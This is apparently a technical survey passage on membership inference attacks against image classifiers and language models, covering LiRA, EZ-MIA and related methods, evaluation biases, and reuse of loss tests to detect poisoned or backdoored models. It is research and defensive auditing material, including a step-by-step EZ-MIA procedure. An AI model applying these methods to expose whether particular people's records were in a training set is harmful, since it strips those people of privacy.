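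In Carlini and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the offline attack identified 7.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the online attack identified 8.4%. For the online attack, they trained 256 shadow models, each on a random half of the images, so the same models could be used for every image. Using more than 64 models brought diminishing returns. With fewer than 64, estimating one standard deviation for all examples worked better than estimating a separate one for each.

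The attacker does not need to know exactly how the target was built. Against a publicly available CIFAR-10 classifier, using shadow models of a different size reduced the true positive rate only from 5% to 4%. A wrong guess about data augmentation (the flipped and shifted copies of images that developers add during training) weakened the attack more.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both are 50.05% accurate, but the first seriously harms the people it identifies, while the second is practically useless.

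On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% accuracy on new images, the loss-threshold attack guessed membership correctly 60% of the time. But it was right for only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which the attack rates as most likely to be members. These are mostly easy images, which the model classifies with confidence whether or not it has trained on them. The 1% of images with the highest losses were all non-members. The attack is therefore good at identifying non-members but bad at identifying members.

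For this reason, Carlini and colleagues report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, blind guessing identifies 0.1% of members. They also plot the ROC curve on logarithmic axes to make the region of low false positive rates visible. The attacks rank differently depending on the measure used. The table includes a 2019 attack by Sablayrolles and colleagues, which sets a threshold for each example midway between the average losses of its IN and OUT models.

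| Attack | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: true positives at 0.1% | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: true positives at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow-model classifier of Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Threshold per example | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% |
| LiRA, online | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The attack with a threshold per example has the lowest accuracy of the four, but its true positive rate at a low false positive rate is second only to LiRA's. Carlini and colleagues started from that attack and added LiRA's other parts one at a time. Using logits raised the true positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 1.7% to 1.9%, fitting Gaussians raised it to 5.6%, and querying the target on flipped and shifted copies of each image raised it to 8.4%.

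### The most exposed examples

A true positive rate is still an average over members, so it can be low even when one person has lost all privacy. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) gives the example of a "model" that outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the training data and 0 otherwise. This model exposes that person completely, but its measured true positive rate on a large dataset is close to zero, and adding more records makes it look even safer.

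Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure LiRA's error rates for each image separately. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack detected 4% of members overall but detected the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images were mislabelled (people labelled "truck"), ambiguous (a bird on a car) or atypical (a boat on land). A model has to memorise images like these, so training on them greatly changes its loss on them.

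Few testers can train 20,000 models. Aerni and colleagues suggest planting a few hundred canaries, which are examples that imitate the most vulnerable ones, and measuring the attack only on those. With 500 randomly mislabelled images as canaries, 64 models gave nearly the same ROC curve as the single most vulnerable image. The 500 most vulnerable natural images were a poor substitute, with a true positive rate of only 63%, because vulnerability drops quickly after the first few. Aerni and colleagues applied this method to five defences against membership inference, adapting the attack to each, and found about ten times as much leakage as earlier evaluations had.

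### When members are rare

Someone accused of being in a dataset will want to know how often such accusations are right. That is the attack's precision, also called its positive predictive value (PPV). If there are γ non-members for every member among the candidates, then:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{TPR} + \gamma \times \text{FPR}}$$

On CIFAR-10, LiRA has a true positive rate of 8.4% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This gives a positive predictive value of 99% when members and non-members are equally common, 89% with 10 non-members per member, 46% with 100, and 8% with 1,000.

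Jayaraman and colleagues apply the formula to theoretical limits. For a model trained with differential privacy at ε = 5, and an attacker with a false positive rate of 1%, the membership advantage could be as high as 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. With 100 non-members per member, about half of the people this best possible attacker flags would still be non-members.

An attacker can keep the PPV high by flagging very few examples. Jayaraman and colleagues built an attack called Merlin, which adds a little random noise to a record 100 times and counts how often the loss rises. Training tends to leave the loss on a member near a local minimum, so most small changes to the record raise it. A second attack, Morgan, also requires the loss to lie between two limits. The lower limit excludes records with extremely low loss, which are often just easy.

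On the shopping records of Purchase-100X, Morgan's PPV was 98.0% with equal numbers of members and non-members, and 97.5% with ten non-members per member. On the news articles of RCV1X, the same change in ratio lowered its PPV from 100% to 93.0%. However, Morgan flagged only about one member in a thousand on Purchase-100X. Merlin's success may also depend on how the target was trained. Carlini and colleagues tested it on more accurate image classifiers than Jayaraman and colleagues had used, and it identified 0.0% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

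### LiRA against better-trained models

LiRA's reputation comes largely from tests that favoured the attacker. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) object that the target models were overconfident on their training data, that testers set the thresholds using the target's true membership labels, and that half of the candidates were members. For each configuration, they trained 256 models, each on a random half of the data, and attacked every model using the other 255 as shadow models.

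Their ordinary models follow the recipe of Carlini and colleagues. The regularised ones add standard measures against overfitting, such as more varied image augmentation, a stronger penalty on large weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Others start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo dataset. The loss ratio in the table is the average loss on new data divided by the average loss on training data. The last two columns give true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with thresholds still set from the target's labels.

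| Data and training | Accuracy on new data | Loss ratio | Online LiRA | Offline LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, regularised | 94.1% | 1.88 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, regularised and pretrained | 97.0% | 1.36 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100, regularised | 68.2% | 1.50 | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100, regularised and pretrained | 83.6% | 1.84 | 2.4% | 0.3% |
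| Traffic signs, ordinary | 98.7% | 1.37 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Traffic signs, regularised and pretrained | 98.9% | 1.01 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Shopping records, ordinary | 94.9% | 1.70 | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Shopping records, regularised | 93.2% | 1.22 | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Regularisation reduced accuracy little or not at all, and it cut the online attack's success on CIFAR-10 to about a quarter. When pretraining was added, the offline attack did no better than guessing. The offline attack was much weaker than the online one even on ordinary models, although Carlini and colleagues had found the two nearly equal.

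On CIFAR-10, regularisation cut the loss ratio from 71 to 1.88 but narrowed the accuracy gap only from 6.3 to 4.7 percentage points, so the accuracy gap would not have predicted this drop. The ordinary network had an average loss of 0.003 on its training images, which means it assigned almost all the probability to the correct label for nearly all of them. Accuracy does not measure this overconfidence. The overconfidence may help explain why Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA could identify a hundred times as many members in some classifiers as in others with the same accuracy gap.

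Across 41 configurations, Jebreel and colleagues found that models with higher loss ratios were more vulnerable. They propose the ratio as a warning sign that takes little compute and requires no attack, but it predicts vulnerability only roughly. In the table, the shopping classifier with a ratio of 1.70 leaks more than the CIFAR-10 classifier with 1.88, and a CIFAR-100 classifier with 10.2 leaks more than a CIFAR-10 classifier with 71. A very low ratio can also mean that a model has learned too little.

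They then took away the attacker's other advantages. For each target, the attacker used the median of the thresholds that would have given the chosen false positive rate on the other models. These are the results for online LiRA on CIFAR-10 with a nominal rate of 0.1%:

| Training | True positive rate | Actual false positive rate | PPV, half are members | PPV, 1 in 10 | PPV, 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
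| Ordinary | 10.2% | 0.10% | 99% | 92% | 51% |
| Regularised | 2.8% | 0.19% | 95% | 73% | 22% |
| Regularised and pretrained | 0.6% | 0.11% | 84% | 37% | 5% |

A stricter threshold helps less than one might expect. Each model had about 25,000 non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.001% allows no false positives. If the tester sets the threshold using the target's own labels, the PPV is therefore 100% by construction. With thresholds from shadow models, the average PPV on the regularised and pretrained networks was 49% when 1 candidate in 100 was a member, but this average combines very different outcomes. An attacker who identifies 0.084% of members, the typical share, has a PPV of 100% with no false positives but less than 20% with one.

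The flagged examples also change from one training run to the next. Jebreel and colleagues repeated the procedure 12 times on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. At a nominal rate of 0.001%, LiRA flagged 4,833 images in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. For 401 images, there was at least one run in which LiRA caught the image in at least half of the models trained on it, without a false positive. No image met this standard in every run. Ranking the images by their likelihood ratios gave steadier results, with a correlation of about 0.83 between runs over the whole dataset.

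### Errors in the measurements themselves

Published figures for LiRA may also be too high because of how testers sample their data. Real training sets come from a large population, but testers usually draw all their training sets from one fixed pool. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, point out that these sets overlap, so the models vary less than they should. The Gaussians that LiRA fits are then too narrow, which makes members look easier to separate from non-members than they are.

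If each training set contains N of the pool's $N_+$ examples, the variance shrinks by a factor of about:

$$f = 1 - \frac{N}{N_+}$$

For two Gaussians, the AUC depends on the distance between the means divided by a combined standard deviation, so the bias multiplies this ratio by $1/\sqrt{f}$. Each set uses half of the pool in Carlini and colleagues' main experiments and in those of Jebreel and colleagues, so $f$ is 0.5. A true AUC of 0.70 would then appear as about 0.77.

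Jälkö and colleagues checked this on census records and medical images by varying the size of the pool while keeping the training sets the same size. The measured AUC rose as the training sets took up a larger share of the pool. Dividing the variances by f corrected the estimates for the medical images. On the census records, it overcorrected when the sets took up a large share of the pool, because some of the variation comes from the training algorithm and does not depend on the pool. Estimating that part separately worked better but requires more models.

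The second problem comes from pooling scores across examples. To measure a false positive rate of 0.1%, testers usually apply one threshold to the likelihood ratios of many examples. The average false positive rate is then 0.1%, but it could be zero for nine-tenths of the examples and 1% for the rest. With a common threshold, more of the false positives fall on the examples where allowing them catches the most members, so the result looks worse for privacy than if every example had the same false positive rate. Jälkö and colleagues found that this overstated the average true positive rate in all their settings. They correct this by subtracting each example's OUT mean from its logit and dividing by its OUT standard deviation, as offline LiRA already does. This gives every non-member the same distribution of scores.

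These corrections reduce LiRA's power to identify individuals more than its advantage over a single loss threshold. LiRA remains strong against overconfident models. On Jebreel and colleagues' ordinary networks, it caught 10.3% of members for CIFAR-10, compared with 8.4% in the original tests, and 15.8% for CIFAR-100, compared with 27.6%. On their regularised and pretrained CIFAR-10 networks, it still caught 0.5% of members, while a single threshold caught 0.1%. But if members are rare, a positive result against such a network is weak evidence about any one person. The most exposed examples can also be at far greater risk than a low average suggests.

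### Replacing shadow models with neighbours

LiRA takes a lot of compute. Jebreel and colleagues needed about 29 hours to train 256 small CIFAR-10 networks, and even one extra training run may be infeasible for a large modern model. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) avoids shadow models. Offline LiRA runs one example through many models that were not trained on it, whereas this method runs many similar examples through the target model. It then fits a Gaussian to the model's logits on those examples and computes the tail probability as before.

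The neighbours must resemble the example without being near-copies of it. If the target has memorised the example, it will also be confident on a near-copy, so comparing the two won't reveal the memorisation. Rita and colleagues either pick the most similar images of the same class from the test data or generate variations with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In their strongest version, they score the generated neighbours on a checkpoint saved early in training, before the model has memorised much. Developers auditing their own models can use this version because they have such checkpoints, which outsiders rarely do.

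They tested the method on 500 mislabelled canaries in each of 64 models. The baseline uses only the target model and does not adjust for each example's difficulty. RelaxLoss is a defence that stops the training loss from falling below a set level. CINIC-10 is an image dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The figures are true positive rates at a 0.1% false positive rate.

| Data and training | Baseline | Neighbours, early checkpoint | Offline LiRA |
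|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 23.4% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10, RelaxLoss | 1.1% | 21.5% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, differentially private | 0.7% | 2.5% | 12.2% |
| CINIC-10, ordinary | 22.9% | 79.1% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.7% |

On ordinary CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 models, the neighbours recover most of LiRA's performance without any extra training, but they recover less when a defence is in place. On ordinary CIFAR-100 models, they add nothing because the baseline is already so strong, but with RelaxLoss they raise the true positive rate from 72.7% to 84.6%.

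These rates are much higher than an attacker should expect on natural data, because mislabelled images are among the easiest to detect. Rita and colleagues also report the best result from 36 settings of the image generator and choose the checkpoint that reveals the most. An attacker without the true membership labels could not make those choices reliably. The method has so far been tried only on small image classifiers, and Rita and colleagues leave language models to future work.

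## Why the test often fails on language models, and when it works

A language model's loss on a text is its average loss per token. For a text of T tokens, each predicted from the tokens before it, that is:

$$\text{loss}(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The loss-threshold attack on this average has the same problem as with photographs, because some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them. A standard software licence has a low loss in almost any language model, and a list of serial numbers has a high one. Several attacks try to adjust for this using only the target model. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (2026) describes two for computer code. Min-K% averages over only the least likely tokens in a file, which leaves out predictable boilerplate, and PAC compares the model's behaviour on the file with its behaviour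 on altered copies. A third attack, Zlib, divides the loss by the compressed size of the text.

### Texts from pretraining

Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which it goes through a very large collection of texts, often only about once. The plain loss attack performs close to random guessing on these texts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *CheckMIABench* on Pythia and OLMo, two families of models whose developers published the training data, its order and copies of the models from partway through training. They took a copy from late in the first pass through the data, using texts from before that point as members and later texts as non-members. The developers had shuffled the data before training, so the two groups differ only by chance.

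With 1,000 texts in each group, the AUC was between 0.506 and 0.513 on Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and 0.505 on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The standard error was about 0.013, so none of these results is distinguishable from 0.5. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack identified at most 1% of members.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, found a somewhat stronger signal in the newer OLMo 2 models. They matched members and non-members on word frequencies and, where they could, on date and quality. Besides pretraining, they tested texts from mid-training, a later phase on selected high-quality data, and from post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. These are the AUCs of the plain loss attack:

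| Parameters | Pretraining | Mid-training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 7 billion | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 13 billion | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 32 billion | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The average over all stages and sizes is 0.65. The best of the 15 attacks that need no labelled examples was Zlib, with 0.68.

The differences between stages come mostly from three sets of purpose-built maths problems. The eight most effective attacks had an average AUC of 0.88 on GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, and 0.90 and 0.74 on the other two sets. On the ten remaining kinds of text, the average was between 0.50 and 0.64. Repetition does not explain the gap, since members from ordinary web pages appeared about nine times each in the training data, while those from the least detectable of the three maths sets appeared 1.5 times. Mathematical content does not explain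 it either, since the average on maths web pages was only 0.57. The loss may therefore be good evidence of whether a model trained on a maths benchmark, even though it is weak evidence of whether it trained on a web page.

The pretraining figures of 0.54 to 0.58 may also be slightly too high, because Shi and colleagues discarded non-members that shared many long word sequences with the training data but did not apply an equivalent filter to members.

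### Why the signal is weak

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that many attacks performed near chance across many kinds of text, with code from GitHub as a clear exception. *Excess Separability* (2026) summarises their explanation: the training set is very large, the model trains on each text about once, and near-duplicates make members harder to distinguish from non-members.

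In *Perturb Your Data*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) found that the plain loss attack became less accurate as the training set grew. They continued training a Pythia model with 410 million parameters on 500 passages from each of three sources, mixed with other text. With 500 million tokens of other text, the attack had an AUC of 0.71 on Wikipedia passages, 0.73 on posts from the forum Hacker News and 0.63 on medical abstracts. With 5 billion tokens, the AUCs fell to 0.55, 0.54 and 0.52.

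The line between members and non-members is blurred partly because of how membership is defined. Suppose a news story is missing from the training data, but the model trained on three other sites that quoted most of it. The story is a non-member, yet the model has trained on nearly all of its sentences and may well have a low loss on it. A tester who calls it a member is wrong by the definition, but has correctly detected that the model absorbed its content. Attackers can exploit this ambiguity. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Really is a Member?* that poisoned training data can push the accuracy of membership tests well below that of random guessing.

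Pretraining does leave some trace of individual texts. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found that LiRA can succeed on pretrained models, though it requires pretraining many reference models.

### When the groups differ for other reasons

For several years, many papers reported much better results than these. Researchers often could not obtain a random split of the training data, so they used old texts as members and texts from after the model's release as non-members. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, consists of Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and after 2023. The later articles cover more recent events, so a classifier can pick them out by their vocabulary.

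In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, without querying the language model. Such a classifier is called a blind or model-free baseline. At a false positive rate of 5%, it identified 94.7% of the WikiMIA members, far more than the best attack proposed on that benchmark. Its success therefore cannot come from anything the model memorised.

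Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025), in *FiMMIA*, extended the check to images. They trained a small classifier to separate members from non-members using standard descriptions of each picture, such as its textures and local shapes, and tested it on held-out pictures. On VL-MIA-Flickr-2k, a benchmark for models that take both images and text, this baseline had an AUC of 98.6%, while the best attack on record had 74.0%. The members in the VL-MIA Flickr benchmark come from MS COCO, an older photo collection, and the non-members are recent photographs from the website Flickr (*Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*, 2025).

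| Benchmark | Members | Non-members | Best reported attack | Model-free baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA-24 | Wikipedia before 2017 | Wikipedia after 2024 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| VL-MIA-Flickr-2k | MS COCO photographs | Recent Flickr photographs | 74.0% | 98.6% |
| VL-MIA-DALL-E | Images from the web | DALL-E images with the same captions | 84.0% | 99.9% |

An attack that scores 74% on the Flickr pictures may have found some real memorisation, but the benchmark can't be used to show it, because guessing from the pictures alone scores higher. Beating that baseline wouldn't prove memorisation either, since a more elaborate baseline might do better and the attack may be detecting the same difference in another way. The benchmarks are still in use. *DistractMIA* (2026) evaluates a new attack on both image benchmarks and presents the DALL-E version as less affected by differences in date.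 It is less affected by date, but its real photographs and generated images are even easier to tell apart than old and new photographs.

A mismatch can also hide a signal. If the members are harder texts, their losses can be as high as those of the non-members, even though the model was trained on them. Shi and colleagues kept their non-members and redrew the members at random, without matching them. On maths web pages, this raised the AUC of the plain loss attack by 0.29 and lowered that of Zlib by 0.31. Across seven kinds of text, the mismatch significantly raised the loss attack's AUC on four and lowered it on two. A tester therefore can't correct for a mismatch by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

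Even careful cleaning can make members and non-members differ. Some benchmarks remove every non-member that overlaps with the training data. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rare document that exists in two copies. If both copies land in the training set, one remains after the developers remove duplicates, but if both land among the non-members, both remain because the testers compare non-members only with the training set. On some splits made this way, a classifier using only word counts reached an AUC of 0.86. On Wang and colleagues' shuffled splits, model-free classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

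### Fine-tuned models and their base models

The test works much better on fine-tuned models, which have been trained further on a smaller dataset. The model usually makes several passes over this data, so each text affects it more. The tester can often also obtain the base model, the version from before fine-tuning. A text with a low loss under both models is probably just easy to predict. If a text's loss is much lower after fine-tuning, membership in the fine-tuning data is a better explanation.

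Fine-tuning also improves a model's predictions on similar texts it did not train on. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a Pythia model on 10,000 educational texts. The loss per token fell on average by 0.393 on members and 0.331 on non-members, so only 0.062 of the drop was specific to members. The largest drops were on terms common throughout the dataset, which the model could learn from any of the texts. A few such tokens can dominate a text's average, so their attack slides a short window along the text and counts how often the fine-tuned model has the lower loss, ignoring the size of the difference. Over eleven datasets, its average AUC was 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the strongest earlier attack.

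Ilić and colleagues deal with the same problem by looking only at tokens that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. Their attack, EZ-MIA (EZ stands for "error zone"), has five steps:

1. Run the text through the fine-tuned model and the base model, and record the probability that each assigns to every token.
2. Keep the error positions, where the fine-tuned model's most likely token is not the one in the text.
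3. At each of these positions, subtract the base model's log probability from the fine-tuned model's. A positive difference means that fine-tuning made the correct token more likely.
4. Add up the positive differences to get P, add up the sizes of the negative ones to get N, and divide P by N.
5. Answer "member" if the ratio is above a threshold, chosen as in LiRA to give the desired false positive rate on known non-members.

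Here is the calculation for the invented sentence "The clinic in Graz reopened on Tuesday", with each word as one token and invented probabilities:

| Token | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Error position? | Difference in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clinic | 0.002 | 0.004 | Yes | +0.69 |
| in | 0.30 | 0.35 | No | Not used |
| Graz | 0.001 | 0.003 | Yes | +1.10 |
| reopened | 0.010 | 0.005 | Yes | −0.69 |
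| on | 0.40 | 0.45 | No | Not used |
| Tuesday | 0.15 | 0.18 | Yes | +0.18 |

P is 1.97 and N is 0.69, so the score is about 2.8.

Error positions are informative because training raises the correct token's raw score most where the model gave that token a low probability. A training step on a text raises the score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so the increase is nearly 20 times as large when p is 0.02 as when it is 0.95. Only texts in the training data receive this increase directly. In a fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, older language model, the correct token had moved up the model's ranking at 69% of error positions in members and 52% in non-members, compared with 32% and 28% at other positions.

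The ratio in step 4 corrects for texts with many rare words, whose probabilities vary widely in both directions. Using the ratio matters less than using only the error positions. In a smaller test on GPT-2-XL, the ratio gave an AUC of 0.895 and averaging the differences gave 0.877, while using the correctly predicted tokens instead of the errors gave 0.797.

The table compares EZ-MIA with the plain loss and with the simplest way to use a base model, which is to subtract the fine-tuned model's loss from the base model's. Each test had 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned all of GPT-2's weights. For Llama-2, which has 7 billion parameters, they used LoRA, a method that takes less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

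| Model and data | AUC: plain loss | AUC: loss difference | AUC: EZ-MIA | True positives at 1%: plain loss | True positives at 1%: loss difference | True positives at 1%: EZ-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, XSum (news) | 0.742 | 0.961 | 0.993 | 5.5% | 14.7% | 82.6% |
| GPT-2, AG News | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.950 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 39.4% |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.725 | 0.810 | 0.984 | 4.1% | 5.2% | 66.3% |
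| Llama-2, XSum | 0.579 | 0.799 | 0.840 | 1.9% | 5.5% | 17.6% |
| Llama-2, AG News | 0.691 | 0.844 | 0.961 | 1.6% | 3.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama-2, WikiText | 0.553 | 0.623 | 0.771 | 1.7% | 2.5% | 9.4% |

Subtracting the losses raises the AUC in every row, but it helps much less at a false positive rate of 1%, where EZ-MIA has its largest lead.

The fine-tuning method matters as much as the attack. On XSum, EZ-MIA caught 99.0% of members when all of Llama-2's weights were trainable, compared with 17.6% under LoRA. For GPT-2, the figures were 82.6% and 1.5%. Larger datasets weaken the signal here too. When the number of members grew from 10,000 to 250,000, the AUC fell from 0.870 to 0.724 for EZ-MIA and from 0.583 to 0.542 for the plain loss. On Enron emails, EZ-MIA had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.89 on four models but never caught more than 3.4% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

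### Transfer to other models

A tester who fine-tunes any open model knows exactly which texts are members, and so can produce unlimited labelled examples for training a classifier. Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues did this with ten models and three collections of text in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). Their classifier receives 154 numbers for each token, taken from the fine-tuned model, the base model and comparisons between the two. They then applied it, without further training, to other models fine-tuned on other data.

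The ten models used to train the classifier were all transformers, the standard design for language models. On seven new transformers, the classifier had an average AUC of 0.908, compared with 0.887 for EZ-MIA and 0.622 for the plain loss. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 17.1% of members, compared with 6.1% for EZ-MIA and 0.9% for the plain loss. It also worked on three models with different designs, with AUCs of 0.963 on Mamba, 0.972 on RWKV and 0.936 on RecurrentGemma. These three seem to be easier targets, since even the plain loss had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.87 on them.

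The classifier transferred better when its training examples were more varied. With 18,000 examples from a single pairing of model and dataset, it had an AUC of 0.998 on new texts from that pairing but only 0.796 on other pairings. With the same number of examples spread over 30 pairings, it reached 0.860 on other pairings. The numbers comparing the two models were the most important input for all four designs. The classifier did worse where the base model already predicted the texts well, as on WikiText with Llama-2 (0.781), probably because Llama-2 had already trained on those Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning then changes little, which leaves little difference between the models to detect.

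Shi and colleagues tested learned attacks on data from all stages of training, where they had no base model to compare with. The attacks transferred less well there. The best had an AUC of 0.68 when trained on the same kind of text it was tested on and 0.61 when trained on other kinds.

### Two lessons for testing whole models

A reference model removes much of the noise caused by some inputs being harder than others, and it works best when it is closely related to the model being tested. In the GPT-2-XL test, EZ-MIA's AUC was 0.895 with the model's own base version as the reference, 0.864 with a copy of the base model fine-tuned on unrelated text, 0.789 with a smaller related model, and 0.591 with a randomly weighted network. Someone who suspects a backdoor should likewise compare the model's losses with those of its clean original or, if that isn't available, a closely related model.

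A loss test can also appear to work because the groups being compared differ in some other way. If all the clean models in a reference pool are small and all the tampered ones are large, a classifier can separate them by size without learning anything about tampering. The equivalent of a model-free baseline is to try to predict which models are clean from facts such as their size, design and training data, without measuring any losses. If that works, a high score on the same pool is weak evidence that the loss test can detect tampering.

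## From classifying examples to classifying models

LiRA needs little change to test whole models, because it already compares the target model with models trained on a given photograph and models trained without it. The result is stated as a conclusion about the photograph, but it also classifies the target model, since the photograph stays the same throughout and only the models differ. The same steps can test for tampering if the comparison models are instead trained with and without poisoned photographs.

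Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, ran an experiment that can be described as classifying either examples or models. They took one image of a handwritten digit, gave it a wrong label and put a checkerboard pattern in its corner. They then trained 100,000 models on the 60,000 images of MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus the altered image, and computed every model's loss on that image. The loss was below 2.64 in 4,922 of the models trained with the image and in 174 of those trained without it. They call this a membership inference attack, but the same threshold also classifies the 200,000 models as poisoned or clean. If half of the models are poisoned, as they are here, 97% of the flagged models are poisoned, but the test misses 95% of the poisoned models.

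The table sets out what happens to each part of the test.

| Part of the test | For an example | For a model | What changes in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | One example | One model | Examples are plentiful, but the tester often has only one suspect model |
| Positive | Member | Tampered with | Membership is a single fact, while tampering takes many forms |
| Measurement | The loss on the example | A statistic over the probe set, such as the average loss | The tester chooses the inputs and the answers to score them against |
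| Comparison | Shadow models trained with and without the example | A reference pool of clean models and, if possible, tampered ones | The tester has to guess how an attacker would have tampered |
| Main source of noise | Some examples are easier than others | Some training runs turn out better than others | A larger probe set does not reduce the noise |

True and false positive rates, ROC curves and the effect of rare positives all apply unchanged to classifying models, but a false positive now means accusing an honest developer of planting a backdoor.

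### Where the idea came from

The move from classifying examples to classifying models appears to have come from several lines of research rather than a single paper, and some of them borrowed openly from membership inference. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, adapted the membership experiment of Yeom and colleagues to guess what kind of data a model was trained on. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, planted backdoors to get a stronger privacy audit than ordinary membership inference could give. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) trains a classifier on the outputs or other features of many shadow models, and lists membership inference among the earlier uses of this technique.

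Other work is similar only in form. Two methods described below plant a backdoor and then test for it, so that people can find out whether a model was trained on their data. Both compare a model's answers on chosen inputs with those a clean model would give, without computing a loss.

Yeom and colleagues' rule compares a loss with the average training loss. None of these papers uses it unchanged to detect an attacker's backdoor. The audit by Jagielski and colleagues comes closest, using a threshold to label whole models "Backdoored" or "Not Backdoored", but the auditors plant those backdoors themselves to measure how private the training method is.

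### Distribution inference

In distribution inference, also called property inference, an attacker tries to learn something about the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of women in it. Suri and Evans define it with a game:

1. The owner picks one of two versions of a population at random. In one version half of the people might be women, and in the other 80%.
2. The owner draws a training set from that version and trains a model on it.
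3. The attacker, who knows both versions, receives the model and guesses which one the owner used.

Poisoning fits this game if one version is the ordinary data and the other is the same data with some mislabelled examples that contain a trigger mixed in. Suri and Evans leave out attackers who can influence training, but they list detecting backdoored models among the earlier applications of property inference.

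*Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2022) proposes two simple attacks for guessing which of two distributions a model was trained on. In the loss test, the attacker collects a test set from each distribution and picks the one on which the model performs better. This requires no other models, but it fails if one test set is easier for every model. The threshold test corrects for this by training 50 models on each distribution. The attacker finds the test set on which the two groups of models differ more, then chooses the cut-off that best separates them. The paper measures performance by accuracy, which the attacker can calculate from predicted labels alone, but notes that the loss would also work. A shorter paper, *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021), defines both tests with the loss.

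The following results are for models that use census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Suri and Evans ran each attack on 1,000 models of each version, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last column is for a classifier that the attacker trains on the weights of 800 models of each version.

| Versions of the training data | Loss test | Threshold test | Classifier on weights |
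|---|---|---|---|
| No white people, or 87% white | 50.1% | 92.4% | 99.9% |
| 38% women, or 65% women | 50% | 62.7% | 62.1% |

The loss test is useless in both rows, probably because nearly all the models do better on the same test set. A hundred reference models are enough to fix this in the first row. The threshold test is not always better, though. On models that detect botnets in network traffic, the loss test was right 63% of the time, while the other two attacks did about as well as guessing.

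The second row also shows how easily a test on models can detect a difference other than the intended one. The weight-reading classifier had a reported accuracy of 97% on the same proportions of women. Suri and Evans nearly matched this with the original set-up, in which the attacker's training data overlapped with the target's and the two versions could differ in size and label mix. With separate data, equal sizes and equal label ratios, the accuracy dropped to 62%, so most of the original success had come from something other than the proportion of women.

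Suri and Evans also convert an attack's accuracy into the number of training records that someone would have to see to guess equally well. Being right 95% of the time is equivalent to seeing 42 records if the two versions have 50% and 52% women, but only two or three if they have 50% and 100%. On most of their datasets, the best attack for choosing between two versions revealed less than two randomly drawn records would. The exceptions were the hand X-ray and citation network datasets, where models leaked far more.

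### Loss thresholds in privacy audits

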